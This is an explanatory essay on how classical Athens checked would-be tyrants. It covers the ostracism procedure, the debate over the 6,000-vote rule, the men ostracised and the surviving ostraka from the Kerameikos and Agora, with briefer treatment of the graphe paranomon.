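# Ostracism and the graphe paranomon: how Athens checked would-be tyrants and dangerous proposals

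## What danger were the Athenians guarding against?

Classical Athens had two unusual legal devices for checking its political leaders. Ostracism allowed the citizens to vote to send one man away for ten years without charge or trial. The graphe paranomon (roughly, "indictment for unlawful proposals") allowed a citizen to prosecute the man who had proposed a decree, on the ground that the decree was unlawful. The Athenians used ostracism only in the fifth century BC. The graphe paranomon appeared before that century ended and lasted until about the end of the democracy in 322.

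### The tyranny of Peisistratus

In Greek usage, a tyrant was a man who had unconstitutionally seized sole power in a free city. The word did not imply that he ruled cruelly. Peisistratus and then his sons ruled Athens as tyrants for much of the time between about 561 and 510 BC. Aristotle or his pupils recounted Peisistratus's rise to power some two centuries later in *The Athenian Constitution*, a history and description of the city's government.

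Three regional parties divided Athens at the time: the men of the Shore under Megacles, the men of the Plain under Lycurgus, and the men of the Highlands under Peisistratus, who had made his name in a war with neighbouring Megara and was considered an extreme democrat. Peisistratus wounded himself, blamed his rivals and asked the people for protection. A man called Aristion proposed that the city give him a bodyguard. The old lawgiver Solon spoke against the motion, claiming to be wiser than those who missed the plot and braver than those who saw it and kept quiet, but the people approved it. Peisistratus then used the guards, who carried clubs, to seize the Acropolis, the fortified hill above the city.

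This first tyranny soon ended when the other two parties combined to drive Peisistratus out. Megacles later brought him back in return for a marriage alliance (supposedly with the help of a tall woman dressed as the goddess Athena), but the alliance failed and he left again. The third time, he came with mercenaries and foreign allies, won a battle, and distracted the citizens with a speech while his men locked up their weapons. Aristotle counts thirty-three years from the first coup to Peisistratus's death, nineteen of them in power, though the intervals he gives for the two exiles leave only about twelve years in power. The stories are too neat to trust in detail, but they are better evidence that an educated Athenian of the fourth century thought a tyranny began with a popular man and a vote.

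Athenians did not remember Peisistratus as a cruel ruler. Aristotle thought his rule closer to constitutional government than to tyranny. He lent money to poor farmers, partly so that they would stay on their land and out of public affairs. He once came in person to answer a charge of homicide, but the prosecutor was too afraid to proceed. His sons Hippias and Hipparchus took over when he died. In 514 two men, Harmodius and Aristogeiton, killed Hipparchus over a private grievance, and Hippias began executing and banishing people. The Alcmaeonids, a great family then in exile, repeatedly tried and failed to overthrow him. A Spartan army under King Cleomenes finally drove him out in 510.

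Athens had a law against tyranny throughout this period. Anyone who tried to set up a tyranny lost his civic rights, as did his whole family, a penalty Aristotle considered very mild. A more basic defect was that nobody could enforce the law once an attempt had succeeded. To stop a second Peisistratus, the Athenians would have to act while he was still a popular citizen with nothing proved against him.

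### Cleisthenes and the new tribes

The fall of Hippias left the leading families free to compete again. The two main rivals were Isagoras, whom Aristotle calls a partisan of the tyrants, and Cleisthenes, an Alcmaeonid. Cleisthenes lost in the political clubs of the upper class, so he turned to the common people and offered them a share in government. Isagoras called back the Spartans under Cleomenes, who expelled seven hundred families on the pretext of an old religious curse, then tried to dissolve the Council and put Isagoras and three hundred of his supporters in charge. The Council resisted, and a crowd besieged Cleomenes and Isagoras on the Acropolis for two days, let the Spartans go on the third, and sent for Cleisthenes.

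Cleisthenes began his reforms, which historians date to 508/7, by replacing the four existing tribes, which were based on descent, with ten new ones. He grouped the demes, the villages and city neighbourhoods of Attica, into thirty blocks: ten around the city, ten on the coast and ten inland. Each tribe received one block of each kind by lot. The old parties of Shore, Plain and Highlands had each drawn on one district, but a family that was strong in one district now shared its tribe with people from two other parts of Attica. This mattered because so much public business was organised by tribe. Each tribe sent fifty men to the Council, fought as a unit in the army and, from a few years later, elected a general.

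Cleisthenes also wanted men to go by the name of their deme, so that nobody could pick out newly enrolled citizens by their family names. The older habit of using the father's name survived, and Aristotle still identifies people by both father and deme.

The reforms broke up regional followings but left prominent men their wealth and reputation. According to Aristotle, the people chose only leaders who had standing among the upper class until Pericles died in 429. Cimon, one of the richest of these men, left his estates unfenced so that anyone could take the fruit, and he fed any member of his own deme who came to his house. Pericles was not rich enough to match this, so he introduced public pay for jurors. Patronage could evidently work quite well within a deme, and there were still prominent citizens with large personal followings after the old tribes were gone.

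### Assembly, Council and courts

Blackwell (2003), in *Athenian Democracy*, counts three main institutions, which were the Assembly, the Council and the people's court.

The Assembly was open to every adult male citizen, but not to women, slaves or resident foreigners, and voted on decrees by show of hands. In the fourth century it met about forty times a year. There were then some 30,000 citizens, and Hansen (2010) estimates in *The Concepts of Demos, Ekklesia, and Dikasterion in Classical Athens* that the meeting place on the Pnyx hill held at most about 8,000 of them. The Athenians nonetheless treated each meeting as a meeting of the whole people. They could change their minds quickly. After the allied city of Mytilene revolted in 428, one meeting ordered the execution of all its citizens, and the next spared everyone but those responsible for the revolt.

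The Council prepared the Assembly's business. The Athenians drew its 500 members by lot for a year, and nobody could serve more than twice. Each tribe's fifty members took a turn running daily affairs, under a chairman who held the post for a night and a day and could never hold it again. The Assembly could not vote on anything the Council had not first considered, and a citizen who got a motion passed in breach of this rule risked prosecution.

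The people's court drew on a panel of 6,000 citizens over thirty. On the day of a trial, officials assigned jurors to courtrooms by lot, using lettered counters and coloured staves, so that nobody could pack a particular court. Aristotle says a court usually had 500 jurors, and two courts could combine for an important public case. The jurors voted by secret ballot, and no professional judge directed them.

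Historians still argue over whether such a jury counted as "the people". This matters for the graphe paranomon, in which a court could cancel what the Assembly had passed. On the older view, the jurors were a sort of committee of the Assembly, so the people were correcting themselves. Hansen holds that the court was a separate body, and his main evidence is vocabulary. In inscriptions and speeches, the word *demos*, "people", refers to the Assembly many hundreds of times, while he finds only one sound case that connects it with jurors. The historian Josiah Ober, his main opponent, replies that Assembly and court were both parts of the citizen body, and that either could stand for the whole. Hansen quotes another scholar's remark that nearly everyone has rejected his conclusion, mostly for different reasons. His count is strong evidence about what Athenians called a jury, but weaker evidence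 about whether they felt that outsiders had overruled them when several hundred ordinary citizens cancelled a decree.

The Athenians also filled nearly all routine offices by lot. In 487/6 they extended the lot to the nine archons, once the chief magistrates, which made that office much less valuable to an ambitious man. They kept elections for military posts, above all for the ten generals. A general could stand again as often as he liked, while a man could hold most civilian posts only once. Ambitious men therefore had two main outlets, the generalship and the speaker's platform.

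### Leaders without an office

Athens had no parties in the modern sense, no general elections and no cabinet responsible for policy as a whole. Policy came from whoever could persuade a meeting. Any citizen could speak, but a small number of men did so often, and the Athenians recognised some of them as leaders of the people whether or not they held a post. Some, like Pericles, were also generals. Others worked through someone else. Damonides of Oia, who was commonly thought to be behind most of Pericles's measures, was eventually ostracised for it.

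Aristotle had a low opinion of the leaders who followed Pericles. He complains that Cleon shouted abuse from the platform with his cloak hitched up, and that Cleophon, a lyre-maker, came to the Assembly drunk and in a breastplate to stop a peace with Sparta. Hansen points out that his treatise takes a critic's view of democracy, so these portraits need some discounting. But such men were indeed hard to hold to account, because of how the Athenians had arranged their controls.

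The Athenians watched their officials closely. A man chosen for office had to pass a public examination before taking it up. Ten times a year the Assembly voted on whether the officials were doing their duty, and a general who lost that vote went before a court. At the end of an official's term auditors checked his accounts, and a court could make an embezzler repay ten times what he had taken. These controls applied only to officials. A man who only made speeches had no accounts to submit and no office to be removed from. If his advice led to disaster, responsibility for the decision lay with the thousands who had voted for it.

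Speakers could face legal action in some cases. Men who plotted to overthrow the state could be impeached. Once a year the Assembly heard complaints against people who had failed to deliver what they had promised it, and a law quoted by the orator Demosthenes set the most severe penalty for deceiving the Assembly, the Council or a court with a promise. But giving bad advice was not conspiracy, and it usually did not involve breaking a promise. A speaker left a record only if he put his name to a formal motion. The graphe paranomon depended on that name, while ostracism did not require a motion at all.

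### Two coups, and the dates from 510 to 322 BC

The democracy fell twice in the fifth century, both times by a vote of the Assembly. In 411, after Athens had lost a huge expedition to Sicily, Pythodorus moved that a special committee draft emergency proposals. The committee first removed the legal penalties for unlawful motions, and the process ended with a council of Four Hundred in control for about four months. Aristotle thought that most of those who voted for the change hoped the king of Persia would be more willing to ally with Athens if it were an oligarchy.

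In 404 Sparta won its long war with Athens, and the Spartan commander Lysander backed the Athenian oligarchs. Dracontides proposed the motion that set up a government of thirty men, and a frightened Assembly passed it. The Thirty put to death at least 1,500 people before democratic exiles fought their way back in 403.

As in these two cases, Aristion's motion for a bodyguard was a named citizen's proposal that led the Assembly to give away its own power or the means of seizing it. The Athenians therefore had reason to worry about the motions put to the Assembly as well as about dangerous men.

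The main dates, all BC, are these:

- 510: a Spartan army expels Hippias.
- 508/7: Cleisthenes reorganises the citizen body.
- 490 and 480: the Athenians defeat Persian invaders at Marathon, and then at Salamis with their Greek allies.
- 488/7: the Athenians hold their first ostracism.
- 462/1: Ephialtes strips the Areopagus, a council of former archons, of most of its political powers.
- 431–404: Athens fights Sparta in the Peloponnesian War and loses.
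- 417–415: the last ostracism, that of Hyperbolus, falls somewhere in these years.
- 411: the Four Hundred take power, a broader oligarchy replaces them, and full democracy soon returns.
- 404–403: the Thirty rule.
- 403: the restored democracy declares an amnesty and begins to separate laws from decrees.
- 338: Philip II of Macedon defeats Athens.
- 322: Macedon puts down a Greek revolt and ends the democracy.

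### Decrees and laws after 403

In the fifth century the Assembly passed permanent rules and short-term measures in the same way, and both had the same legal force, according to *Nomothesia in classical athens* (2013). Hansen, in *Nomos ep' andri in Fourth-Century Athens*, explains that Athenians could call the same enactment a *nomos* (law) when they had its content in mind and a *psephisma* (decree) when they meant the vote that had passed it.

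From 403/2 the Athenians distinguished between laws and decrees. A law had to be a general rule that bound all Athenians indefinitely, while a decree dealt with a particular matter or ran for a limited period. Sending an embassy required a decree, for instance, but changing the rules of inheritance required a law. The Assembly continued to pass decrees, but new laws now needed the approval of *nomothetai*, "lawmakers", whom the Athenians drew by lot from the same panel of 6,000 as the jurors. Historians disagree about the exact procedure. A citizen could challenge a decree through the graphe paranomon, and could bring a separate prosecution against someone who proposed an unsuitable law.

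Hansen argued that the distinction between laws and decrees remained clear until 322, though many scholars used to believe that it soon broke down in practice. The inscriptions favour his view. Only about a dozen laws survive on stone from these eighty years, but some 550 decrees do, and none of them clearly shows the Assembly laying down a general and permanent rule.

The orator Andocides, defending himself in court a few years after the change, had the clerk read out the new rules. Under one rule, no decree of the Council or Assembly could override a law. This gave the prosecutor in a graphe paranomon a fixed standard to hold a decree against, which the Assembly could not change by a simple vote. Another rule prohibited any law aimed at an individual that did not apply to all citizens alike, unless an Assembly of six thousand approved it by secret ballot. A note to the English translation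 on Perseus, an online library of classical texts, interprets this exception as a reference to ostracism.

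## How was an ostracism held?

No copy of the law on ostracism survives. The historian Marek Węcowski inferred in a 2022 book that the Athenians published at least part of it when they revised their laws between 410 and 399, and *Athenian ostracism and its original purpose* (2023), a review of the book in Bryn Mawr Classical Review, finds this reasonable. We know the procedure mainly from three later writers, none of whom had seen an ostracism. Aristotle wrote about 325 BC, some ninety years after the last one. Philochorus wrote *Atthis (fragments)*, a history of Athens and its territory, some sixty years after Aristotle, and his description survives only because dictionary compilers copied it. Plutarch wrote *Life of Aristides, 7* around AD 100. *Residential Restrictions on the Athenian Ostracized* (Figueira 1987) argues that their accounts probably go back to one earlier local history,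 so where they agree they may only be repeating the same book.

### The yearly question

The Athenians divided the official year into ten civic months, called prytanies, one for each tribe's turn at running the Council. In the sixth, which fell around January or February, the Assembly voted on whether to hold an ostracism that year. Aristotle lists this vote among the business of that month's main meeting, along with the corn supply, the defence of the country, and complaints against professional accusers and men who had broken promises to the people. He describes it in the present tense, so the Athenians were apparently still holding the vote in the 320s, although they had not chosen to hold an ostracism for about ninety years.

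The historian Cartledge describes this first vote as a show of right hands, decided by a majority. The citizens voted only on whether to hold an ostracism, and nobody had to propose a name, so a majority could agree that someone ought to go while having different men in mind. Colin Leach's review of the book for Classics for All reports that Węcowski thinks this vote probably required a very high attendance.

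If the first vote was yes, the vote with potsherds (*ostrakophoria*) followed in the eighth civic month. In Aristotle's time the first four months of the civic year had thirty-six days each and the other six had thirty-five, so the two votes would have been between five and fifteen weeks apart. The usual estimate is two months. Salamanca (2023) points out in *Pruning of the People* that the interval left plenty of time for informal argument about whom to send away, most of which took place outside the official meetings.

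### The vote in the Agora

On the day, officials fenced off part of the Agora, the main public square, leaving ten entrances. Philochorus says the fence was made of boards, Plutarch mentions railings, and a later dictionary has ropes. The citizens went in by tribe. Nobody explains why there were ten entrances, but they were probably meant to make cheating harder. A tribe's fifty councillors came from its various demes and would have had a good chance of recognising a stranger or a man coming round for a second time.

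Each voter brought an ostrakon (plural ostraka), a piece of broken pottery on which he had scratched or painted a name. There was no list of candidates, so he could name a general, a man who only made speeches, or a neighbour he disliked. A voter who could not write could ask somebody else to do it, and Plutarch tells of one who unknowingly asked the man he was voting against. The voters handed in their ostraka with the writing face down so that nobody nearby could read the names. The nine archons and the whole Council supervised.

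The archons then sorted the ostraka by name and counted them. The man named on the most had to leave Athens. This did not require a majority, though it may have required a minimum number of votes against him.

### The figure of 6,000

Most of the ancient accounts mention the number 6,000, but they disagree about what it measured. Plutarch treats it as a minimum turnout. He says that the archons first counted all the ostraka together and that the ostracism was void if there were fewer than 6,000. According to Philochorus, the man with the most votes had to have at least 6,000 against him. Pollux, who wrote a dictionary in the second century AD, gives the same rule, saying that a man went into exile if 6,000 ostraka were cast against him.

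The two rules can give different results from the same vote. Suppose the citizens hand in 7,500 ostraka, of which 3,200 name one man, 2,900 name his rival, and 1,400 name other people. Under Plutarch's rule, the turnout is high enough and the first man leaves, although most voters named somebody else. Under Philochorus's rule, he stays because he is 2,800 votes short. At the same share of the vote, he would be ostracised only if more than 14,000 people voted.

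The two rules also encourage different tactics. If 6,000 is the minimum turnout, friends of the man with the most votes against him can save him by staying at home. In the invented case, 1,501 absences would cancel the vote. Staying at home does not help him if the 6,000 must all be votes against him.

Most modern historians follow Plutarch, whose account of the procedure is the most detailed. More ancient texts support Philochorus, but they resemble one another so closely that their number does not count for much. There is also a practical objection to Philochorus's version. If an ostrakophoria drew only the 8,000 or so people who could fit on the Pnyx for an Assembly meeting, three quarters of them would have had to write the same name for anyone to be ostracized.

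This objection is weaker than it looks, because the Athenians held the ostrakophoria in the Agora, not on the Pnyx. Węcowski observes that the Agora's layout makes a turnout well above 6,000 much more plausible. Voters did not all have to sit and listen to speeches, so presumably they could come and go. The reviewer in Bryn Mawr Classical Review, who had firmly supported Plutarch's version, says this point made him reconsider.

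Węcowski rejects both rules. He thinks an ostrakophoria had no minimum, and the man with the most votes went into exile however few people had turned up. He suggests the figure of 6,000 came from Theophrastus, a pupil of Aristotle who wrote a large work on laws. The Assembly of Theophrastus's time needed 6,000 votes for certain decisions, so he assumed ostracism had worked the same way and added the number to his explanation of the law. Philochorus and others then copied it, and Plutarch's version is a variant of the same mistake.

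The reviewer was "decidedly unconvinced" by this theory, which requires setting aside what both versions plainly say in favour of a speculative chain of copying from one author to the next. Figueira's work suggests a further difficulty, since he doubts that Philochorus took his information from Theophrastus. Both could have used an older history of Athens, in which case the figure may have been in circulation before Theophrastus wrote. Figueira attributes the disagreement over the figure's meaning to later writers who garbled or over-generalised what they had read.

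A record of a failed ostrakophoria could settle the matter, but none survives. Plutarch's rule still seems the most likely of the three. It resembles the requirement in the laws of 403 that six thousand citizens take part in a secret ballot on any measure aimed at one person. But Węcowski thinks this resemblance misled Theophrastus, so it is weak evidence by itself.

### Ten years away

The man with the most votes had ten days to settle his private business and leave. Figueira suggests he would have been wise to go by ship, since departures from the harbour were public and nobody could later accuse him of missing the deadline.

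The ostracised man had to stay away for ten years. Philochorus says the Athenians later reduced the term to five, but a reviewer in Bryn Mawr Classical Review considers the evidence for ten overwhelming. The shorter term may be a generalisation from one case, such as that of the general Cimon, whom the Athenians recalled early. The historian Theopompus wrote that they sent for him before five years had passed.

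Ostracism was much milder than ordinary banishment. The exiled man kept his property and its income, and Salamanca notes that his family could stay in the city. After ten years he returned with his full rights as a citizen. The Assembly could also recall him early by decree, as it did with Cimon.

At first an ostracised man could apparently live anywhere outside Athenian territory. In 481/0, when the Persian king Xerxes was about to invade Greece, the Athenians recalled everyone they had ostracised. According to Plutarch (*Life of Aristides* 8), they did so mainly because they feared that Aristides would join the Persians and take other citizens with him. Plutarch also says that they repealed the law of ostracism, which cannot be right, because they used it again about ten years later. At the same time as the recall, they limited where future exiles could live. Anyone who broke these limits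 lost his civic rights for good, which implies that an exile who obeyed them kept his.

The limits referred to two capes: Geraestus, the southern tip of Euboea, east of Attica, and Scyllaeum, on the Peloponnese, south-west across the Saronic Gulf. It is disputed which side of them exiles had to stay on, and two English versions of the same sentence in Aristotle give opposite answers. In Frederic Kenyon's translation, exiles "must live between Geraestus and Scyllaeum". In the version in California State University, Northridge's (CSUN) collection of ancient texts on ostracism, they are forbidden to live nearer to Athens than either cape.

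The surviving Greek text has the word for "within", as in Kenyon's version. But Philochorus says that an exile could not come nearer than Geraestus, so many editors suspect a copying error. Some change "within" to "outside", a difference of one letter in Greek, and others add a missing "not". Figueira prefers to add the "not", arguing that the capes were landmarks for a man leaving by sea, who was not to land or settle until he had passed one of them.

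His case depends largely on where the exiles lived. Aristides spent his exile on Aegina, an island in the Saronic Gulf with constant traffic to Athens, and a Greek proverb about a bronze ox there suggests that several other early exiles did too. From Aegina they could easily keep in touch with their friends and supporters. After the change, exiles lived outside the gulf, Themistocles in Argos and Cimon apparently in the Chersonese, the modern Gallipoli peninsula. The one possible exception is Thucydides son of Melesias, a rival of Pericles, whom some late and confused biographies may place on Aegina.

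Węcowski hesitantly takes the opposite view, that exiles had to remain inside the gulf. This would have made some sense in 481, when the Athenians feared losing prominent men to Persia and might have wanted them nearby. It is harder to reconcile with the later movements of Themistocles and Cimon, so Figueira's interpretation seems better.

### How it differed from a trial

An ostracism had no prosecutor, unlike an Athenian trial, in which a named prosecutor accused a particular man of a particular offence. The Assembly decided to hold an ostracism before anyone had formally mentioned a name, and the thousands of people who voted shared responsibility for the result. The man who lost therefore had no accuser against whom he could bring a case in return.

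There was also no charge, so a voter, unlike a juror, did not have to decide whether anyone had done something wrong. The historian Diodorus, in a passage in the CSUN collection, says that each citizen named the man he thought most able to destroy the democracy. Some voters may have understood the question this way, but nobody checked their reasons. Diodorus and Plutarch both say that ostracism did not punish wrongdoing, and Pollux says that people reproached the exiled man for his excellence.

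An ostracism involved no charge, so there was no defence. A defendant in court spoke for himself before the jury voted, but nobody made formal speeches for or against the possible victims of an ostracism. A man who expected to do badly could only try to win people over in the weeks between the two votes. The penalty was the same for everyone ostracised. Courts could impose fines, loss of rights or death depending on the case, but the voters at an ostrakophoria could not lengthen a man's exile or take his house, however much they hated him.

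Any adult male citizen could vote in an ostracism, while jurors were older men chosen by lot. The courts could try as many people in a year as prosecutors brought before them, but the Athenians could ostracize at most one man a year, so removing a group of conspirators this way would have taken years.

### Who introduced the law, and when?

Aristotle and Philochorus both attribute the law to Cleisthenes, and Aristotle places it among the reforms that began in 508/7. Aristotle also says that the Athenians first used it two years after Marathon, in 488/7, against Hipparchus son of Charmus, a relative of the tyrants. He explains the delay by the people's usual leniency and the confidence they gained from the victory.

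The evidence against them is a quotation from Androtion, an Athenian politician who wrote a history of the city before Aristotle did. The quotation, which survives in Harpocration's Roman-period dictionary, describes Hipparchus as the first man to be ostracised and says that the law had been "then first" enacted, because of suspicion of Peisistratus's circle. If "then" means the year of Hipparchus's exile, the law dates from 488/7.

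Some historians have accepted this later date, partly because it removes the odd twenty-year gap between the law and its first use. Karl Julius Beloch remarked that nobody makes such a weapon and then leaves it unused for two decades. Antony Raubitschek tried to keep both the later date and Cleisthenes' authorship by suggesting that Cleisthenes came out of retirement to propose the law in 488/7. Donald Kagan, in *The Origin and Purposes of Ostracism*, replied that there is no evidence for this return.

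Kagan defends the earlier date. Androtion was writing about 150 years after these events, so his "then" could easily cover twenty years. Kagan thinks Androtion was correcting a popular legend that King Theseus was the first victim of ostracism, and meant only that the law was not that old. Aristotle took much of his history from Androtion, and names Cleisthenes as the law's author without any sign that he is contradicting his main source. Hands, in *Ostraka and the Law of Ostracism*, warned that nobody can be sure what date Androtion had in mind without the full context of the quotation. Other scholars, including Węcowski, believe Harpocration or someone who shortened his dictionary garbled the passage.

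Most historians now accept that Cleisthenes wrote the law. The twenty-year gap before the first ostracism is not very strong evidence against this. The law required the Assembly to vote every year on whether to hold an ostracism, and the Athenians could keep voting no, as they did for far longer than twenty years after the last one. Leaving a new law unused is stranger than leaving an old one unused, but Kagan argues that Cleisthenes wanted the law mainly as a threat.

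A fifteenth-century Byzantine manuscript in the Vatican describes an earlier kind of ostracism, in which the Council voted and a little over two hundred ostraka were enough to exile a man. Some scholars have treated this as a real first stage of the law. Węcowski, in *The So-Called “Buleutic Ostracism” and the Ekphyllophoria*, dismisses it as late Byzantine nonsense, and the reviewer of his book agrees that it is worthless as evidence. Other Greek cities held similar votes, including Argos, Megara and Syracuse, where the citizens wrote on leaves. But these votes all seem to be later than the Athenian law, so Cleisthenes probably did not copy it from one of them.

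## Who was ostracised, and what do the surviving ballots show?

Between 487 and about 416 BC, the Athenians ostracised someone ten to fourteen times, including five times from 487 to 482. No ancient list survives, so historians have built one from Aristotle, who covers the 480s almost year by year, Plutarch's biographies, and scattered remarks by orators. The first ostracism, in the civic year 488/7, is listed here under 487 because the vote took place in spring.

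| Year BC | Man | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 487 | Hipparchus son of Charmus | Certain | Aristotle |
| 486 | Megacles son of Hippocrates | Certain | Aristotle |
| 485 | Name unknown | Certain | Aristotle, who mentions a third friend of the tyrants |
| 484 | Xanthippus, father of Pericles | Certain | Aristotle |
| 482 | Aristides son of Lysimachus | Certain | Aristotle, Plutarch |
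| 471 | Megacles, for a second time | Probable | The orator Lysias; some 4,400 ostraka |
| about 470 | Themistocles | Certain | The historian Thucydides, Plutarch |
| 460s | Menon son of Meneclides | Doubtful | Mainly the 670 ostraka against him |
| 461 | Cimon | Certain | Plato, Plutarch |
| about 460 | Alcibiades the Elder | Certain | Lysias |
| about 443 | Thucydides son of Melesias | Certain | Plutarch |
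| 440s or later | Damon son of Damonides | Probable | Aristotle, Plutarch |
| after 450 | Callias son of Didymus | Doubtful | A speech of disputed authorship; seven ostraka |
| 417–415 | Hyperbolus | Certain | The historian Thucydides, Plutarch |

Ten ostracisms are certain. Adding Damon and the second exile of Megacles makes twelve, and adding Menon and Callias makes fourteen. Węcowski also counts twelve cases as practically definite, according to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review article on his book, and he rates Menon and Callias as probable. Lysias claimed in the 390s that the Athenians had ostracised both Megacles and the elder Alcibiades twice. Węcowski accepts this for Megacles, because the ballots support it, but not for Alcibiades.

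Aristotle calls Pericles' adviser Damon "Damonides", probably giving the father's name by mistake. *Die Ostraka vom Kerameikos* (Brenne 2018) catalogues the ostraka from the Kerameikos, a cemetery and potters' quarter on the edge of the city, and four of them name Damon son of Damonides.

### Themistocles, Cimon and Thucydides son of Melesias

Themistocles was an architect of the Greek victory at Salamis in 480. Kirshner (2016), in *Legitimate Opposition, Ostracism, and the Law of Democracy in Ancient Athens*, describes the foreign policy quarrel that followed, in which Themistocles thought Sparta was the main danger to Athens, while Cimon and Aristides were more worried about Persia. Themistocles had made a large fortune and spent it on his reputation. Plutarch says that he wearied people by reminding them of his services, and that he built a temple near his house to Artemis "of the Best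 Counsel", meaning his own.

Aristotle and Plutarch both credit Themistocles with increasing the power of the common people, so hostility to democracy was probably not the reason for his exile. He went to Argos. The Spartans then accused him of plotting with Persia, and the Athenians condemned him for treason in his absence. He went over to Persia only after that, and ended his life governing a city for the Persian king. His defection therefore does not show that the voters who exiled him had foreseen it.

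Cimon commanded the fleet against Persia in the 470s and 460s. He admired Sparta, and in 462 he persuaded the Assembly to send him with an army to help the Spartans put down a revolt of their serfs. The Spartans became suspicious of the Athenians and sent them home. Plutarch says that Cimon then tried to undo Ephialtes' new reform of the Areopagus, and that his enemies brought up his friendship with Sparta and old gossip about his sister Elpinice. The Athenians ostracised him the next spring. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates says they did it so that they would not hear his voice for ten years.

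Kirshner notes that Athens had many other critics of democracy and left most of them alone. In his view, the Athenians singled Cimon out because his wealth and his ties to Sparta, a rival city, gave him influence that did not depend on the people. But Cimon had been rich and friendly to Sparta for years before 462, when his policy failed in public and his opponents won a major vote. The timing suggests that many voters were choosing between two policies.

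Thucydides son of Melesias (not the historian) was related to Cimon by marriage and took over his following. Nearly everything we know about his career comes from Plutarch's *Life of Pericles*. Plutarch says he had his supporters sit together in the Assembly instead of scattering among the crowd, which made their numbers count for more. He attacked Pericles for wasting public money on the buildings of the Acropolis. Pericles offered to pay for them himself and put his own name on them, and the people shouted at him to spend whatever he liked from the treasury.

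Plutarch treats the ostracism as the end of this contest. Kirshner notes that the ostracism seems to have come well after the argument about the buildings, and Brenne calls the usual date of 443 far from certain. Thucydides is still the clearest case of voters removing the leader of an organised opposition. As far as anyone knows, he had no private army, no foreign backing and no plans to overthrow the constitution.

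### Why Pericles escaped

Pericles looked like an obvious candidate. He was well born, his father had been ostracised, and he had no serious rival for years after Thucydides left. Plutarch says that old men noticed how much he resembled Peisistratus in voice and face, and that the young Pericles kept out of politics for fear of ostracism. When he entered public life, he took the side of the common people.

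Kirshner, following Ober, argues that this choice protected him. Pericles had great power, but he had to keep persuading the Assembly, and he built up no source of influence that the voters could not take away. In a story from Plutarch that fits this argument, a Spartan king asked Thucydides whether he or Pericles was the better wrestler. Thucydides replied that whenever he threw Pericles, Pericles denied having fallen and convinced the people who had seen it happen.

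The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because it can account for almost any outcome. If the Athenians had ostracised Pericles in 443, historians would probably cite his control of the building fund as evidence of independent power. A simpler explanation for his survival is that more people wanted to expel someone else. Brenne's catalogue has only two ballots against Pericles and 64 against Thucydides.

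### Aristides and the illiterate voter

Aristides had a reputation for honesty and was known as "the Just". In Plutarch's story, a countryman who could not write handed him a potsherd during the ostrakophoria of 482, without recognising him, and asked him to write "Aristides" on it. Aristides asked the man what harm Aristides had done him. The man said that he had done none and that he did not even know Aristides, but was tired of hearing him called the Just everywhere. Aristides wrote the name and gave the sherd back.

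Plutarch wrote this story nearly six centuries later, and Kirshner reports that historians do not believe it. It makes its hero look good and the voter look foolish, which suited writers who disliked democracy. Kirshner still thinks it is evidence that the Athenians could ostracise men who had no dangerous power. An invented story is poor evidence for that, though it shows what later Greeks were willing to believe about the voters.

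A voter could quite naturally have asked a neighbour for help writing a ballot. Brenne found that voters had evidently written many of their ballots in or near the Agora on the day, often on whatever was lying about. The ballots also show that irritation with Aristides outlasted his exile. Of the Kerameikos ostraka, 53 name him, and most of these seem to come from a vote held in 471, about a decade after he returned.

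### The recalls

The general recall before Xerxes' invasion brought back Xanthippus after less than four years and Aristides after about two. Kirshner says Megacles also returned. Soon afterwards, in 479, Aristides commanded the Athenian troops at Plataea and Xanthippus led the Athenian ships at Mycale, the two battles that ended the invasion. It would have been much harder to bring the two men back as generals if they had lost their property and rights, as a man condemned in court might have.

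Hipparchus was the exception. About 150 years later, the orator Lycurgus told a jury that Hipparchus had failed to appear for his treason trial, and that the people had sentenced him to death and melted down his statue to make a pillar for the names of traitors.

Plutarch gives a romantic account of Cimon's return. In 457 the Athenians met a Spartan army at Tanagra, north of Attica. Cimon arrived in armour to fight with his tribe, but the Council would not allow it, because his enemies said he meant to lead the Spartans against the city. He told his friends to clear themselves of the same suspicion. A hundred of them died fighting around his armour, and the Athenians were so moved that they recalled him, on a motion by Pericles himself.

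Theopompus agrees that Cimon was recalled early. But Cimon is next definitely known to have taken part in public affairs in about 451, when he arranged a truce with Sparta, and by then his ten years would have been over. The early recall may well have happened, but it is less certain than the recall of 481/0.

### Eleven thousand ballots

Archaeologists have found roughly 11,000 ostraka in Athens. Brenne lists 9,367 from the Kerameikos. Osborne's 2023 review of *Die Ostraka vom Kerameikos* gives 1,337 for the older finds from the Agora. Sickinger's *Ostraka from the Athenian Agora* (2017) adds a provisional 277 from newer excavations there, most of them from the 480s.

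The largest group of surviving ballots by far is the Kerameikos deposit. In 1966 and 1969, excavators found more than 8,500 ostraka in an old channel of the river Eridanos, where the Athenians had dumped them as fill. The review of Brenne's catalogue in Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2020) explains that nearly all of them must come from a single vote, because over a thousand either fit together with another ballot or come from the same pot as one, and the matching pieces were scattered through different layers. Groups of voters had evidently broken up pots and shared out the pieces.

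Brenne dates the vote to 471. One ballot describes Menon as a former archon, so it cannot be earlier than 472. Themistocles has the second-most votes, so he was still in Athens, and he went into exile in 470 at the latest. Some of the pottery is too late for the exile of Megacles in 486, with which earlier scholars had connected the ballots.

Brenne counts 4,433 ballots against Megacles in the whole Kerameikos, the figure used here, while Węcowski gives 4,176. The gap probably comes from how each count treats ballots with only the name Megacles, since the catalogue has about 4,180 entries that also name his father and about 216 that do not. By either count, he received around half the votes in the deposit. In the Kerameikos as a whole, Themistocles had 1,611 votes, Callias son of Cratius 733, Menon 670 and Cimon 473.

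The deposit also bears on the dispute over the figure of 6,000. More than 8,500 people voted in 471, well above Plutarch's minimum turnout of 6,000, and Węcowski is right that the Agora could handle a large crowd. Philochorus's rule required 6,000 votes against Megacles alone. Given Megacles's share of the surviving ballots, that would have taken a turnout of about 11,500, so some 3,000 ballots would have to be missing. This is possible, so the deposit supports Plutarch's version but does not quite rule out Philochorus's.

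### Insults, accusations and obscure names

Most voters wrote only a man's name, usually with his father's name or his deme. The 2020 review counts 111 Kerameikos ballots with a hostile remark, just over 1%, and eight with a drawing that seems to comment on the man.

Some voters added comments or drawings to their ballots, and Osborne gives examples. One voter wanted Leagrus gone "because he was a traitor". Others called Callias son of Cratius a Mede, meaning a Persian or a friend of the Persians. One told Cimon to take Elpinice with him when he left, so the gossip about them in Plutarch was already circulating in Cimon's lifetime. Several reminded Megacles of the curse on his family, which the Spartans had used as a pretext in 508. Menon's critics repeatedly called him simple. The drawings include a Persian archer and a fox, which is apparently a comment on the cunning of Megacles's family.

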